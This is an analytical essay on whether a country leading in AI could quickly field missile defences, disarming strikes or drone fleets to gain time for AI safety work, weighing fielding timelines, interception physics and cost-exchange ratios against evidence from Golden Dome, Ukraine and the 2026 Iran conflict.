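Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon under President Biden, thinks people in AI often confuse a technical breakthrough with a government adopting it. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he gives the example of Replicator, a Pentagon initiative to buy thousands of cheap autonomous systems. Replicator needed only 0.05 percent of the defence budget, but moving that money took more than 40 briefings to Congress. More money doesn't always help, because the factories that make advanced missiles can expand only slowly.

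In the same interview, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, says that Britain's Royal Air Force does not expect an autonomous fighter aircraft to be viable before 2040. Horowitz suspects that armed forces underestimate how quickly AI will improve, but that they may be right about how long a new aircraft takes. The AI could be ready well before 2040, but bureaucracy and budgets could delay the aircraft.

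Others expect the same problem even if AI improves very quickly. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two researchers argue that it takes far longer to test a breakthrough, work it into military doctrine and change the bureaucracy than to make the technical advance. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it.

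However, a government could remove some of these delays if it were frightened enough. In another report, GAO blames part of the waste and delay on a budget process that makes the Pentagon secure long-term funding before it knows what it needs. Leading companies adjust their plans as needs change, and finish faster.

Wartime Ukraine builds about 1.5 million drones a year, according to the ChinaTalk interview. Joshi explains that it sets aside many peacetime rules, accepts lower standards, has a strong software industry and still uses many Chinese parts. The United States could copy some of this in an emergency, but American law restricts Chinese parts in military drones, and a leader preparing to confront China could hardly depend on them.

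Armed forces can also adopt software much faster than hardware. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven targeting software, in Operation Epic Fury. But *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some early uses in the US services had fallen short of the hype. The leader would probably gain most quickly from AI that improved its existing weapons, because new satellites or missiles would face the full delay however good the AI that designed them.

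### The timing test

A simple test of the strategy is to compare the fielding time with the lead. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, roughly today's US lead over China, and needs 24 months to field its weapons, the low end of Pimpale's range. After seven months, the rival's AI is as good as the leader's was at the start. By the time the weapons are fielded, the rival has had AI that good for 17 months (24 − 7). It could have spent those months on its own weapons, countermeasures or better AI.

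| Example | Time needed, in months | How long a rival seven months behind has had the leader's starting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap long-range weapon, ready to demonstrate (Peck) | 3 | Not yet |
| Aires Tide, flight-tested (Aerospace Testing International) | 5 | Not yet |
| Disarming strike, low estimate (Pimpale) | 24 | 17 months |
| Disarming strike, high estimate (Pimpale) | 60 | 53 months |
| Average major US programme (GAO) | Over 144 | Over 137 months |

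Only the first two examples pass the test, and both end with a demonstration instead of weapons in service.

A supporter of the strategy could reply that a rival with equal AI could still lag in weapons. If the rival began an identical programme in month 7 and also took 24 months, its weapons would arrive in month 31, giving the leader seven months of military superiority. To turn this into lead time, the leader would have to use those months to make the rival stop, by threat or force.

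The rival might also build faster than the leader. An article from the Modern War Institute argues that AI ideas spread so quickly that the advantage goes to whoever has the resources to build on a breakthrough and field it first. Pimpale thinks China has the stronger industrial capacity, so it might finish first despite starting later. The rival could also avoid some of the leader's mistakes by watching its tests.

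The leader could also lose its lead if it slows its own AI development while it waits for the weapons. If it stops improving its AI for safety, the rival will be 17 months ahead when the weapons arrive in month 24. Even if it continues at half speed, the rival will catch up ten months before then. To avoid being overtaken before month 24, the leader can slow down by at most 29 percent (7 ÷ 24), which would use up its entire seven-month lead.

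The leader could instead keep developing AI at full speed, but two years of progress might make its systems far more dangerous. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the leader's models would handle tasks about 100 times as long after two years. A model that began with tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours would end with tasks that take more than a year of full-time work. Test results may exaggerate what models can do in practice, but after racing through the period in which it hoped to be careful, the leader could hardly count on its AI still being weak enough to supervise easily.

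### Would the lead grow in the meantime?

Supporters can also reply that a seven-month lead will grow. Pimpale expects a flywheel effect, in which a country with better AI uses it to improve its AI faster than its rivals can. To extend its lead from seven months to 24 over two years, the leader would have to advance about 1.7 times as fast as the rival throughout. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic suggests this may be possible.

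But if the lead grows because AI speeds up AI research, the leader has started the intelligence explosion it meant to postpone. It might build its most powerful AI systems before it has the weapons that were supposed to give it time to make those systems safe.

Even a growing lead would not fully pass the timing test. The rival would still reach the leader's original capability in month 7 and could then start work on similar weapons. The leader's newer AI might improve the leader's weapons or shorten the remaining design work, but the physical work would still take time.

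The reply is stronger if the lead grows because the rival slows down. For example, the leader could restrict the rival's access to chips or stop it from copying American models, without speeding up its own AI. But measures that held the rival back for two years would provide two years for safety work even without the weapons, which could add protection afterwards.

### The cost of moving computing and staff to weapons

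A weapons programme would also divert resources that help keep the leader ahead. Suppose the leader moves 20 percent of its AI research effort to weapons, and its AI progress slows by the same proportion. Over 24 months it would lose 4.8 months of its lead, leaving just over two months.

The loss could be smaller. Halving an AI company's computing does not necessarily halve its progress, and some weapons work needs little of that computing. The laboratories that designed Aires Tide, for example, ran a commercial model on their own supercomputers. Moving people may cause a larger loss than moving computing, because experienced AI researchers are hard to replace and those who work on secret weapons need security clearances.

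Preparation also takes time. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking how long a country would need to get its computers working on a national purpose once it decided to. If this took six months, a country with a seven-month lead would use up most of it before the AI had designed anything. They also warn that a country that invests too much in the wrong path can fall behind others that chose better.

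Slower AI progress is not in itself a loss for a careful leader, but it shortens the lead, and the leader benefits only if people do safety work in the meantime. If the leader moved the same 20 percent to safety research, it would also lose about 4.8 months of its lead, but would gain two years of additional safety work.

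## Could AI-designed missile defence cancel a nuclear deterrent?

Even if the leader built its weapons in time, its most important rival would still have nuclear weapons. China and Russia can both retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. This second-strike capability limits how hard anyone can press them. Sam Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but when an issue matters enough to the Russians, they can always threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war.

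Nuclear weapons also protect small countries. North Korea has 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it fairly safe from invasion. The political scientist James Fearon uses this example in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons, the stronger side could expect to win a contest between major powers, but that such a contest is now more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win.

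A government would probably care a great deal if the country leading in AI ordered it to shut down its own AI programme. To force it to stop, the leading country would first have to weaken its second-strike capability. In the same interview, Nikita Lalwani listed three ways to do so: destroy all of the government's nuclear weapons, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences that stop whatever it launches. Missile defence is the most politically attractive, because a perfect shield would protect the leading country without an attack on anyone.

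### Interception in each phase of flight

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns its fuel in a few minutes and then coasts through space. One launched from North Korea would reach Boston, 11,000 km away, in about 40 minutes. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American Physical Society, explains why such a missile is hard to stop at any point in its flight.

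During the boost phase, the missile's burning engines make it easy to see, and it has not yet released any decoys. But the phase lasts only three to five minutes for most current missiles, and less for some, such as North Korea's solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170 seconds. The defence would need about 45 seconds to detect that missile and work out its course, leaving about two minutes for an interceptor to reach it. Ships and ground bases are often too far away for their interceptors to arrive in time.

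The midcourse phase, when the warhead coasts through space, lasts 20 to 30 minutes. Interceptors have time to come from thousands of kilometres away, but they have to distinguish the warhead from decoys. With no air to slow it down, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release balloons that look like warheads, or hide the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like the decoys. The interceptor's kill vehicle, the part that collides with the target, detects these objects only as points of light until a few seconds before impact.

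In the terminal phase, the warhead falls back into the atmosphere. Air resistance slows light decoys more than the warhead, so the defender can tell them apart but has less than a minute to act. Interceptors must therefore already be close to the target. The US Army's THAAD system, designed for shorter-range missiles, protects an area about the size of a military base. A country would need a great many such systems to cover all its cities.

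### Why most interceptors in orbit are out of position

Interceptors in orbit can pass directly over a rival's launch sites, which makes them suitable for hitting missiles in the boost phase. But they cannot stay there, because each one circles the Earth while the Earth turns beneath it.

Lamb and colleagues consider an interceptor that accelerates to 4 km per second and can reach a slow-burning missile about 1,000 km away. A circle with that radius covers about 0.6 percent of the Earth's surface, so if the interceptors were spread evenly around the globe, more than 99 percent of them would be too far away at any given moment. The fleet must also grow with the number of missiles launched together, because each interceptor can be used only once.

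The table gives the fleet sizes that Lamb and colleagues estimate would be needed to defend most of the United States against North Korean missiles. The estimates leave out Alaska and some northern cities, which would be harder to protect.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire at once | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One slow-burning Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
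| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One fast-burning Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Against fast-burning missiles, giving people half a minute to decide whether to fire more than doubles the size of the fleet needed. A government trying to save money would be tempted to let the system fire almost automatically.

New interceptors drift into range after about 200 seconds, so an attacker does best to launch many missiles from one area in quick succession. A submarine can do this easily, firing about one missile a minute by Pimpale's estimate.

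### How many warheads would get through?

The United States already has a small national missile defence system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. The interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. Lamb and colleagues report that operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead.

Suppose the defenders fire four interceptors at each warhead, and each interceptor has an independent 55 percent chance of success. All four miss with probability 0.45⁴, or about 4 percent, so the defence stops a given warhead 96 percent of the time. President Trump cited a similar figure, 97 percent, in 2017. But the 44 interceptors are enough for only 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 is 0.959¹¹, or about 63 percent, so at least one gets through about 37 percent of the time.

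Decoys make this worse. One missile carrying a single warhead and ten convincing decoys would use up all 44 interceptors.

Operators could make the interceptors last longer by firing one at a warhead, checking whether it hit, and firing again only if it missed. With a limit of four shots per warhead, they would use about 1.7 interceptors on average instead of four, and 44 interceptors could deal with about 25 warheads. But this takes time and requires sensors that can confirm that a warhead has been destroyed. The current system has never been tested this way.

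The calculation also assumes that interceptors fail independently of one another. This may be wrong if they share a design flaw or all chase the same decoy. In the extreme case, they all succeed or fail together, so firing four is no better than firing one, and there is a 45 percent chance that every warhead gets through.

Even 55 percent may be optimistic. The military scripted the tests, and in all the successful ones it chose a time when the sun would light up the target against a dark sky. Only two tests used targets that imitated the warheads of ICBM-range missiles, and by 2021 no test had included complex countermeasures.

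A far better shield that stopped each warhead with 99 percent probability would still let through four out of 400 on average, and it would stop all 400 only about 2 percent of the time (0.99⁴⁰⁰). According to Lamb and colleagues, one warhead exploding over a major American city could kill a million people. For a 90 percent chance of stopping all 400, the shield would have to stop each one with about 99.97 percent probability.

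Interceptors with a 55 percent success rate could in theory reach either standard if there were enough of them. Six per warhead would give a slightly more than 99 percent chance of stopping each one, and eleven would give 99.97 percent or better. Defending against 400 warheads would therefore take 2,400 or 4,400 interceptors, assuming that they fail independently and that there are no decoys. If each warhead came with ten convincing decoys, the defence would need 11 times as many interceptors.

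Defences against conventional missiles do not have to be nearly as good as defences against nuclear ones. In 2024, Israeli and American forces stopped perhaps 60 to 80 percent of a barrage of medium-range missiles aimed at air bases. That counted as a success, but it would have been a disaster if one of the missiles that got through had carried a nuclear warhead to a city.

### From Star Wars to Golden Dome

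The United States has spent about $400 billion in 2020 dollars trying to build missile defences over more than 65 years. One system, Safeguard, became fully operational in 1975, and Congress voted to stop funding it the same year. It protected only missile silos, because defending the whole country against a Soviet attack would have been extremely expensive.

President Reagan wanted much more. His Strategic Defense Initiative, nicknamed Star Wars, investigated beams of atomic particles and lasers, including X-ray lasers powered by a nuclear explosion. Researchers launched a particle accelerator on a short flight into space, but nobody put a beam weapon into production. Many of the weapons were too hard to power, aim or keep cool. Developers increasingly hoped to use the beams to tell warheads from decoys, which takes less energy than destroying a warhead.

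Brilliant Pebbles, a 1987 proposal for 10,000 small interceptors in orbit, was the part of the initiative closest to current plans. In 1988 GAO reported an estimate of $1.6 billion to produce several thousand of them, which Pimpale converts to $0.9 million to $1.5 million each in today's money. The programme shrank in the early 1990s, and the government cancelled it in 1993, before anyone could find out whether the interceptors would be that cheap.

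President Trump revived the idea in January 2025 with an executive order for the system now called Golden Dome. The order called for defences against missiles from every kind of adversary, including Russia and China. Trump first put the price at $175 billion and said the system would be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029, according to AP's *Trump's proposed Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

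The Pentagon's current priorities are narrower. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said on 17 September 2026 that it would first protect against a small attack by a "rogue" state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, would mainly connect existing defences, and the second, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as lasers and better sensors (*Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, Arms Control Today, 2026).

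In August, Guetlein announced that 12 companies had passed the first of four tests in a competition to build interceptors for use in orbit. The companies tested parts of their systems on the ground, such as propulsion and the transfer of data from sensors. Flight tests start in 2027, when companies must show that they can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. The Space Force will pay $126 million to each team that succeeds, and expects to award $3.2 billion in prizes overall. It has not yet decided whether a full fleet is feasible.

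Congress provided $24 billion for missile defence in a 2025 budget law, including $5.6 billion for interceptors in orbit. Trump has asked for another $18 billion for Golden Dome in 2027, but John Thune, the Senate majority leader, thinks Congress is unlikely to provide it.

Guetlein puts the programme's cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates about $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that could do what the executive order asked. Guetlein says outside estimates are based on a misunderstanding of the Pentagon's design. The Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on that design.

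About $720 billion of the $1.2 trillion would go on 7,800 satellites carrying interceptors. Each satellite would cost $22 million and last only five years, because the thin air at such low altitudes would drag it down (SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*). The fleet could stop up to ten ICBMs launched at nearly the same time (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*). The system would also have up to 180 long-range interceptors on the ground, about four times as many as today. It would still probably fail to stop an all-out attack (Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026)).

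Golden Dome could use AI in the software that connects its parts. Winter-Levy thinks AI could help predict a missile's path, combine data from different sensors and speed up decisions. None of the milestones announced so far requires AI that designs new weapons.

### Could AI make a shield affordable?

The usual measure of whether missile defence is worth buying is the cost-exchange ratio, the amount a defender must spend to cancel each dollar the attacker spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the ratio is ten to one and the attacker can win by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a rival without equally good AI still paid $1 million per missile, the ratio would fall to one to ten and the defender could outbuild the attacker.

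Real cost ratios start out much worse for the defender. A modern ICBM costs about $20 million, and Lamb and colleagues estimate that a defender using interceptors in orbit would have to spend 1,000 times as much to counter each one added to a salvo. The Congressional Budget Office's figures imply a cost of $72 billion over 20 years for each missile the orbital fleet could stop simultaneously, or 3,600 times the price of the missile.

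Pimpale thinks AI could cut costs enough for the United States or China to put 100,000 interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion. Half would pay for launching 100,000 tonnes at $100 per kilogram. Launches now cost about $1,600 per kilogram, and the lower price assumes that SpaceX's large Starship rocket becomes fully reusable. The other half would pay for the interceptors at $100,000 each, a price Pimpale gets by adjusting the Brilliant Pebbles estimate for mass production and for AI doing most of the engineers' work.

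The total depends almost entirely on these two prices. The table compares them with Lamb and colleagues' figure for SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites and the Congressional Budget Office's figure for Golden Dome.

| Basis for the price | Cost per interceptor | Cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's forecast with AI | $0.2 million, including launch | $20 billion |
| Starlink's price per tonne | $3 million, including launch | $300 billion |
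| Congressional Budget Office's satellite price | $22 million | $2.2 trillion |

Starlink is probably the best guide to what an efficient company can do without advanced AI. Pimpale's price is one-fifteenth of Starlink's, even though an interceptor must also manoeuvre violently and hit a missile. If the interceptors lasted five years, 20 years of protection would take four fleets and cost $80 billion even at Pimpale's price. The United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence, so it could afford that, and perhaps even the Starlink price if it cared enough.

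A fleet can be affordable and still have a poor cost-exchange ratio. Pimpale assumes that each extra missile in a salvo requires another 10,000 interceptors in orbit. At $200,000 each, they would cost $2 billion, or 100 times the price of a $20 million missile. Lamb and colleagues estimate 3,600 interceptors per fast-burning missile, allowing time to decide, which would lower the ratio to 36 to one. The attacker would still have the advantage. Pimpale's one-to-ten example doesn't show this because it compares a single interceptor with a single missile, leaving out the interceptors that are in the wrong place.

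This problem is smaller for interceptors on the ground. Pimpale expects AI to cut their price from about $70 million to $3 million each, excluding silos, which several interceptors would have to share to keep costs down. At that price, the 2,400 interceptors in the earlier example would cost about $7 billion instead of $168 billion. Pimpale also wants each interceptor to carry dozens of small kill vehicles, and notes that a past US programme explored ones as light as 10 pounds (4.5 kg).

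Suppose one interceptor carries 20 kill vehicles, still costs $3 million, and faces a missile with 16 warheads. Using six kill vehicles per warhead would take 96, which would fit on five interceptors costing $15 million in total. The missile costs $20 million, so the ratio could reverse. But adding ten convincing decoys per warhead would raise the cost of the defence to about $160 million. An AI-designed ground-based shield would therefore need to tell warheads from decoys as well as use cheap interceptors.

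Pimpale proposes telling decoys from warheads by firing laser pulses at each object. A pulse would boil off a thin layer of the object's surface, and the escaping vapour would push a light decoy slightly off course but hardly move a heavy warhead. Strategic Defense Initiative researchers had a similar idea, and lasers have improved a great deal since then. No one has yet shown that the method can sort a large cloud of objects during an attack.

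Recent experience also gives some reason to doubt the price forecasts. The Pentagon expects to spend $18 billion over the lifetime of its next ground-based model for 31 interceptors, more than half a billion dollars each. AI might remove much of that cost, but interceptors have been getting more expensive, and AI would have to reverse that trend to make them cheap.

### Why a shield matters most after a first strike

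Pimpale does not expect even an AI-designed shield to stop an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal. In his argument, the shield would intercept the weapons that survive a disarming first strike. He thinks a defence against this weaker retaliation is plausible.

A first strike and a missile shield strengthen each other. Suppose a rival has 400 warheads and a first strike destroys 95 percent of them, leaving 20. A shield with a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead would have an 82 percent chance of stopping all 20 (0.99²⁰), compared with a 2 percent chance of stopping all 400 without the first strike. The first strike could also leave the rival's forces disorganised and less able to attack the shield.

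However, many of the surviving warheads would be together on submarines, so they would not be a random 5 percent. Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If the attacker missed a submarine carrying that many, the same shield would have only a 13 percent chance of stopping them all (0.99²⁰⁰).

This is why much of the debate concerns submarines and mobile launchers. Missile silos stay in one place, but submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided because neither crew heard the other. AI could help to find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. Even without AI, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War.

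AI may make mobile launchers easier to find. Winter-Levy points out that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and that software can learn to recognise launchers from pictures of military parades. The launchers' owners can respond with cheap measures such as decoys and nets over roads.

A leader might hope never to carry out the attack. Pimpale suggests that if it openly built the necessary forces, a rival that saw no hope of retaliating might give in without a fight. But this would be a threat of nuclear attack, which is very different from using missile defence to gain some months for safety research. The rival would also have several years of warning while the leader built the fleet.

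### Why the leader would need near certainty

Fearon doubts that any of this would work against a rival that had prepared its forces well. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform correctly at nearly the same moment, and some of the rival's weapons might be where nobody had looked. If an operation has 1,000 essential steps and each works 99.9 percent of the time, all 1,000 work only 37 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Backup systems would improve the odds, but planners would have to know which steps needed them.

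A government could not find out through tests whether AI-designed missile defence would cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. It can test one interceptor against one missile, but not a whole shield against the rival's real arsenal, and it cannot rehearse a first strike. Better AI would improve simulations, but they would still rest on guesses about the rival's equipment and plans. Fearon argues that leaders would have trouble telling whether the new forecasts were more accurate or just more convincing.

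In the interview, recorded on 24 November 2025 and published by 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that AI would need reliable examples to learn the difference between decoys and warheads, and that rivals have strong reasons to hide those examples. A rival that knew others were watching could alter its missile tests so that their AI learned the wrong differences. The defenders might discover the mistake only during a real attack.

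Some countermeasures do not depend on the rival having good AI. The rival can choose a missile's route at random, so that no opponent could predict it, however intelligent. Winter-Levy says adding decoys is often much cheaper than adding interceptors. A rival can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, and Fearon suggests that a desperate country might try to smuggle a weapon in. He seems to doubt that a defender's AI could detect every attempt.

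Pimpale answers that a leader with better AI could respond to each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. This is plausible for software, such as the program that guides a kill vehicle. It is less convincing when the leader has to build a new fleet of satellites to counter a cheap decoy balloon.

A leader considering an attack must also be almost sure that no warhead will get through, while the rival needs only a reasonable chance that one will to deter the attack. In the earlier example, a first strike that destroyed 95 percent of the warheads and a shield that stopped 99 percent of the rest still left an 18 percent chance of losing at least one city. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI system had found every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it and be certain enough to attack.

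Most presidents probably would not. But Pimpale notes that authoritarian governments and countries already at war may be more willing to accept losses, and a government that thought it was about to lose control of its future might take a risk that would normally seem insane. Winter-Levy also accepts that AI could create dangerous periods when one side's abilities improve faster than the other can adapt. Here he worries more about better analysis of existing intelligence than about a new shield, because a rival can see thousands of satellites going up but may not notice that the other side has become much better at interpreting old data.

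On present evidence, the sceptics have the stronger case that missile defence won't cancel a major power's deterrent. Lamb and colleagues expect US defences to remain weak for the next 15 years even against North Korea, and most of the unsolved problems they describe would be harder to solve against Russia or China. Fast progress in AI could make that forecast too pessimistic, particularly about costs, but it would not give a government a way to check that the defences work before relying on them to protect its cities.

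### What a limited shield could do

A leader could still use missile defence to protect its data centres. This is much easier because a data centre occupies a small area and its owner can keep working after losing a few. Suppose a rival fired two ordinary missiles at each of 20 data centres, and the defences stopped 90 percent. On average, four missiles would get through and destroy at most four sites. If the sites were equal in size, the leader would lose up to a fifth of its computing but could continue its safety work with the rest.

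Terminal defences could be placed next to each site, where the atmosphere would help them tell warheads from decoys. Their range is too short to protect a whole country cheaply, so they would pose little threat to a rival's nuclear deterrent, though they would not stop a desperate rival from using its nuclear weapons.

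## What could drones and other conventional weapons add?

A leader in AI might leave its rival's nuclear forces alone and try to become much stronger in conventional weapons, many of which are cheaper and quicker to build than a missile shield. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, listed technologies that he expected to matter in a conventional war in about 2040, and suggested that AI could develop them much sooner. An AI could do this without being superhuman if it did 20 years of ordinary engineering in a short time. Kokotajlo thought a 20-year lead in military technology might let a small group take over the world, much as the conquistadors took over empires in the Americas. He wrote as an amateur, and guessed that with real expertise he would delete about a third of the list.

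If the rival is seven months behind and both sides advance equally fast, a 20-year gap in military technology requires about 34 years of progress per year (20 divided by 7/12). That is roughly three times the rate Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence.

### What a 20-year lead might include

Kokotajlo expected better command and intelligence to matter more than everything else on the list combined. Guided weapons can already hit almost anything if the attacker knows where it will be, so the side that finds the other first has a huge advantage. AI could combine data from satellites, spy drones and other sensors, and warn of an attack before human analysts looked at the images. An army without such help would fire missiles at empty positions and be outflanked.

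Automatic aiming would change fighting at close range. In the simplest version, a camera and computer fire a rifle when the bullet will hit. A more advanced version would also move the barrel, perhaps with small jets of gas. Soldiers fire most of their bullets to keep the enemy behind cover, with little hope of hitting anyone. A gun that could wait silently and hit whoever looked out would keep the enemy there with far less ammunition. It could also shoot down drones if mounted on a tripod.

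Kokotajlo estimated that a small drone with a grenade-sized explosive would cost $10,000, including up to $2,000 for its computer. At that price, a swarm of 1,000 drones that could find their own targets and crash into them would cost about $10 million, roughly the price of a tank. He guessed that an automatic gun would shoot down only about ten before the others destroyed it. When a commenter objected that such a gun might stop all 1,000, Kokotajlo agreed that it could shoot down far more than ten on open ground, but said he had been imagining city streets, where the drones would appear only seconds before they hit. He also pointed out that a defender has to spread its guns over everything it wants to protect, while an attacker can send the whole swarm to one place.

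Cheap launch to orbit would let the leader put up more satellites and watch the rival's territory continuously, though the rival might fill those orbits with debris. Kokotajlo also imagined SpaceX's Starship carrying 50,000 small drones to a city anywhere in the world, with 20 minutes' warning at best. A nuclear-armed country might mistake the rocket for a nuclear attack. He suggested sending one rocket every 15 minutes, so that the other side could wait to see what was inside, but this gives up much of the surprise. He also suggested using the rockets only against countries without nuclear weapons, which rules out China.

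### Drone prices and output in 2026

Drones turned out to be much cheaper than Kokotajlo assumed. *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) describes an attack with a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers through its camera. The $10 million in Kokotajlo's example would buy 25,000 of these $400 drones instead of 1,000 of his. However, each needs a pilot, whereas Kokotajlo's drones would find their own targets. Adding the $2,000 computer from his example would raise the price to $2,400 per drone, so the price of a tank would still buy more than 4,000.

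Output has also grown quickly. Ukraine made about 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, far more than the 1.5 million drones a year given in the ChinaTalk interview. In October, its defence ministry reported that drone deliveries had risen almost 3.7 times compared with the same period of 2025 (Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). President Zelensky wants to double total drone output from 10 million a year to 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

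The United States leads in AI but is far behind Ukraine in drone production. *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to order fewer than 200,000 small attack drones by February 2027. Ukraine makes that many in eight or nine days.

The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian drones cause over 80 percent of Russian battlefield casualties, and that any big offensive has to cross a zone about ten miles deep on either side of the front where drones attack anything that moves. Russian forces used to attack in groups of 30 to 50, but RBC-Ukraine says the number of drones has changed that. Both armies hang nets over their supply roads to protect them from drones, as Kokotajlo had predicted.

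Much of his list for 2040 therefore arrived some 15 years early, without advanced AI to design it. This supports his judgement about which weapons would matter, but they no longer amount to a 20-year lead. Ukraine and Russia both have them, and neither has been able to overrun the other. This might encourage a leader that only wanted to stop an invasion, but it is less promising for one that hoped to coerce a rival.

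### How quickly both sides copied and countered the Shahed

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Wired-Gov's *Clear Warning* (2026) calls the conflict the first major war between states in which both sides used drones and loitering munitions from the start. Loitering munitions can search for a target from the air before crashing into it. Iran relied heavily on the Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone that can fly up to 2,000 km and costs $20,000 to $50,000 (Horowitz and Kahn, *First Ukraine, Now Iran*).

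In the first eight days of March, the United Arab Emirates detected 1,422 Iranian drones (CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*). If defenders had fired one $4 million Patriot interceptor at each, they would have spent $5.7 billion to stop about $50 million worth of drones. They would also have used up more than two years' production at the 2025 rate of about 600 interceptors a year. Defenders can often shoot down up to 80 percent of a drone barrage, but the rest of a large barrage can still do a lot of damage.

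Ukraine had already found a cheaper defence, a small drone that intercepts other drones. The table shows the cost-exchange ratio for a Shahed priced at $35,000, assuming every shot hits.

| Defender's weapon | Price per shot | Spent to cancel each dollar of attacking drone |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot (Horowitz and Kahn) | $4 million | $114 |
| Coyote, a cheaper interceptor (Horowitz and Kahn) | $125,000 | $3.57 |
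| Ukrainian interceptor drone (CSIS) | $2,000–4,000 | $0.06–0.11 |

Interceptor drones miss fairly often. Ukrainian officials put their success rate at over 60 percent, so stopping one Shahed takes about 1.7 interceptors on average. This raises the defender's cost, but only to between 10 and 19 cents for each dollar the attacker spends. By December 2025, Ukraine's forces were receiving nearly 950 interceptors a day. The United States had no comparable supply when the war with Iran began, and asked Ukraine for help.

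The Shahed spread just as quickly. Iran supplied it to Russia after 2022, and Russia began making its own version, with better navigation and a larger warhead. American engineers then copied the Shahed. Their version, LUCAS, costs $35,000 (Forecast International's *Operation Epic Fury is the United States’ Cheap Drone Moment* (2026)) and went through the Pentagon's buying process in 18 months. The US commander in the region has called it "indispensable", according to The War Zone. The Russian version may also have reached Iran, since markings on wreckage in the Emirates suggest that Iran fired at least one drone built in Russia, fitted with a Russian navigation system that resists jamming.

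### Precise mass

Horowitz calls this kind of warfare "precise mass", which he and Kahn define as the large-scale use of cheap, increasingly autonomous weapons with accurate guidance. Precision guidance is about 50 years old, and commercial factories can make many of the parts, so small countries and even militias can now do what once took a major air force. In the Red Sea, the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, fired drones costing about $20,000 each at American ships, which used $2 million missiles to stop them.

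In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz explains that having a weapon first gives the greatest advantage when each unit is very expensive and only armed forces would want the technology. Stealth aircraft gave the United States a large advantage because there was no commercial market to help others catch up. Cheap weapons made from commercial parts spread much faster. Armies can also win with other people's inventions, as Prussia did when it beat France in 1870 by making better use of railways, rifles and the telegraph.

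Horowitz has a stake in the subject, because he pushed for the American copy of the Shahed while he was at the Pentagon, but the history of that drone supports his view. It also means that a leader in AI has to choose between weapons it can build within a short lead, most of which a rival can copy, and weapons like stealth aircraft, which are hard to copy but take so long to build that the lead may be gone before they enter service.

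Better AI does little to prevent this copying. Gupta and Reddie (2026) report in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine uses AI models about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than a data-centre chip. A country whose best AI is seven months behind could easily run models this small. Gupta and Reddie also describe a data set from China for training software to recognise radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers.

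A rival at war, or in fear of one, would probably need less than the 18 months that LUCAS took, which reflects the pace of American procurement. China already makes many of the parts in Ukraine's drones. The leader would therefore probably not get an 18-month head start, which would be more than twice its seven-month lead in AI. A rival can also counter a weapon without copying it, as Ukraine did with its interceptors.

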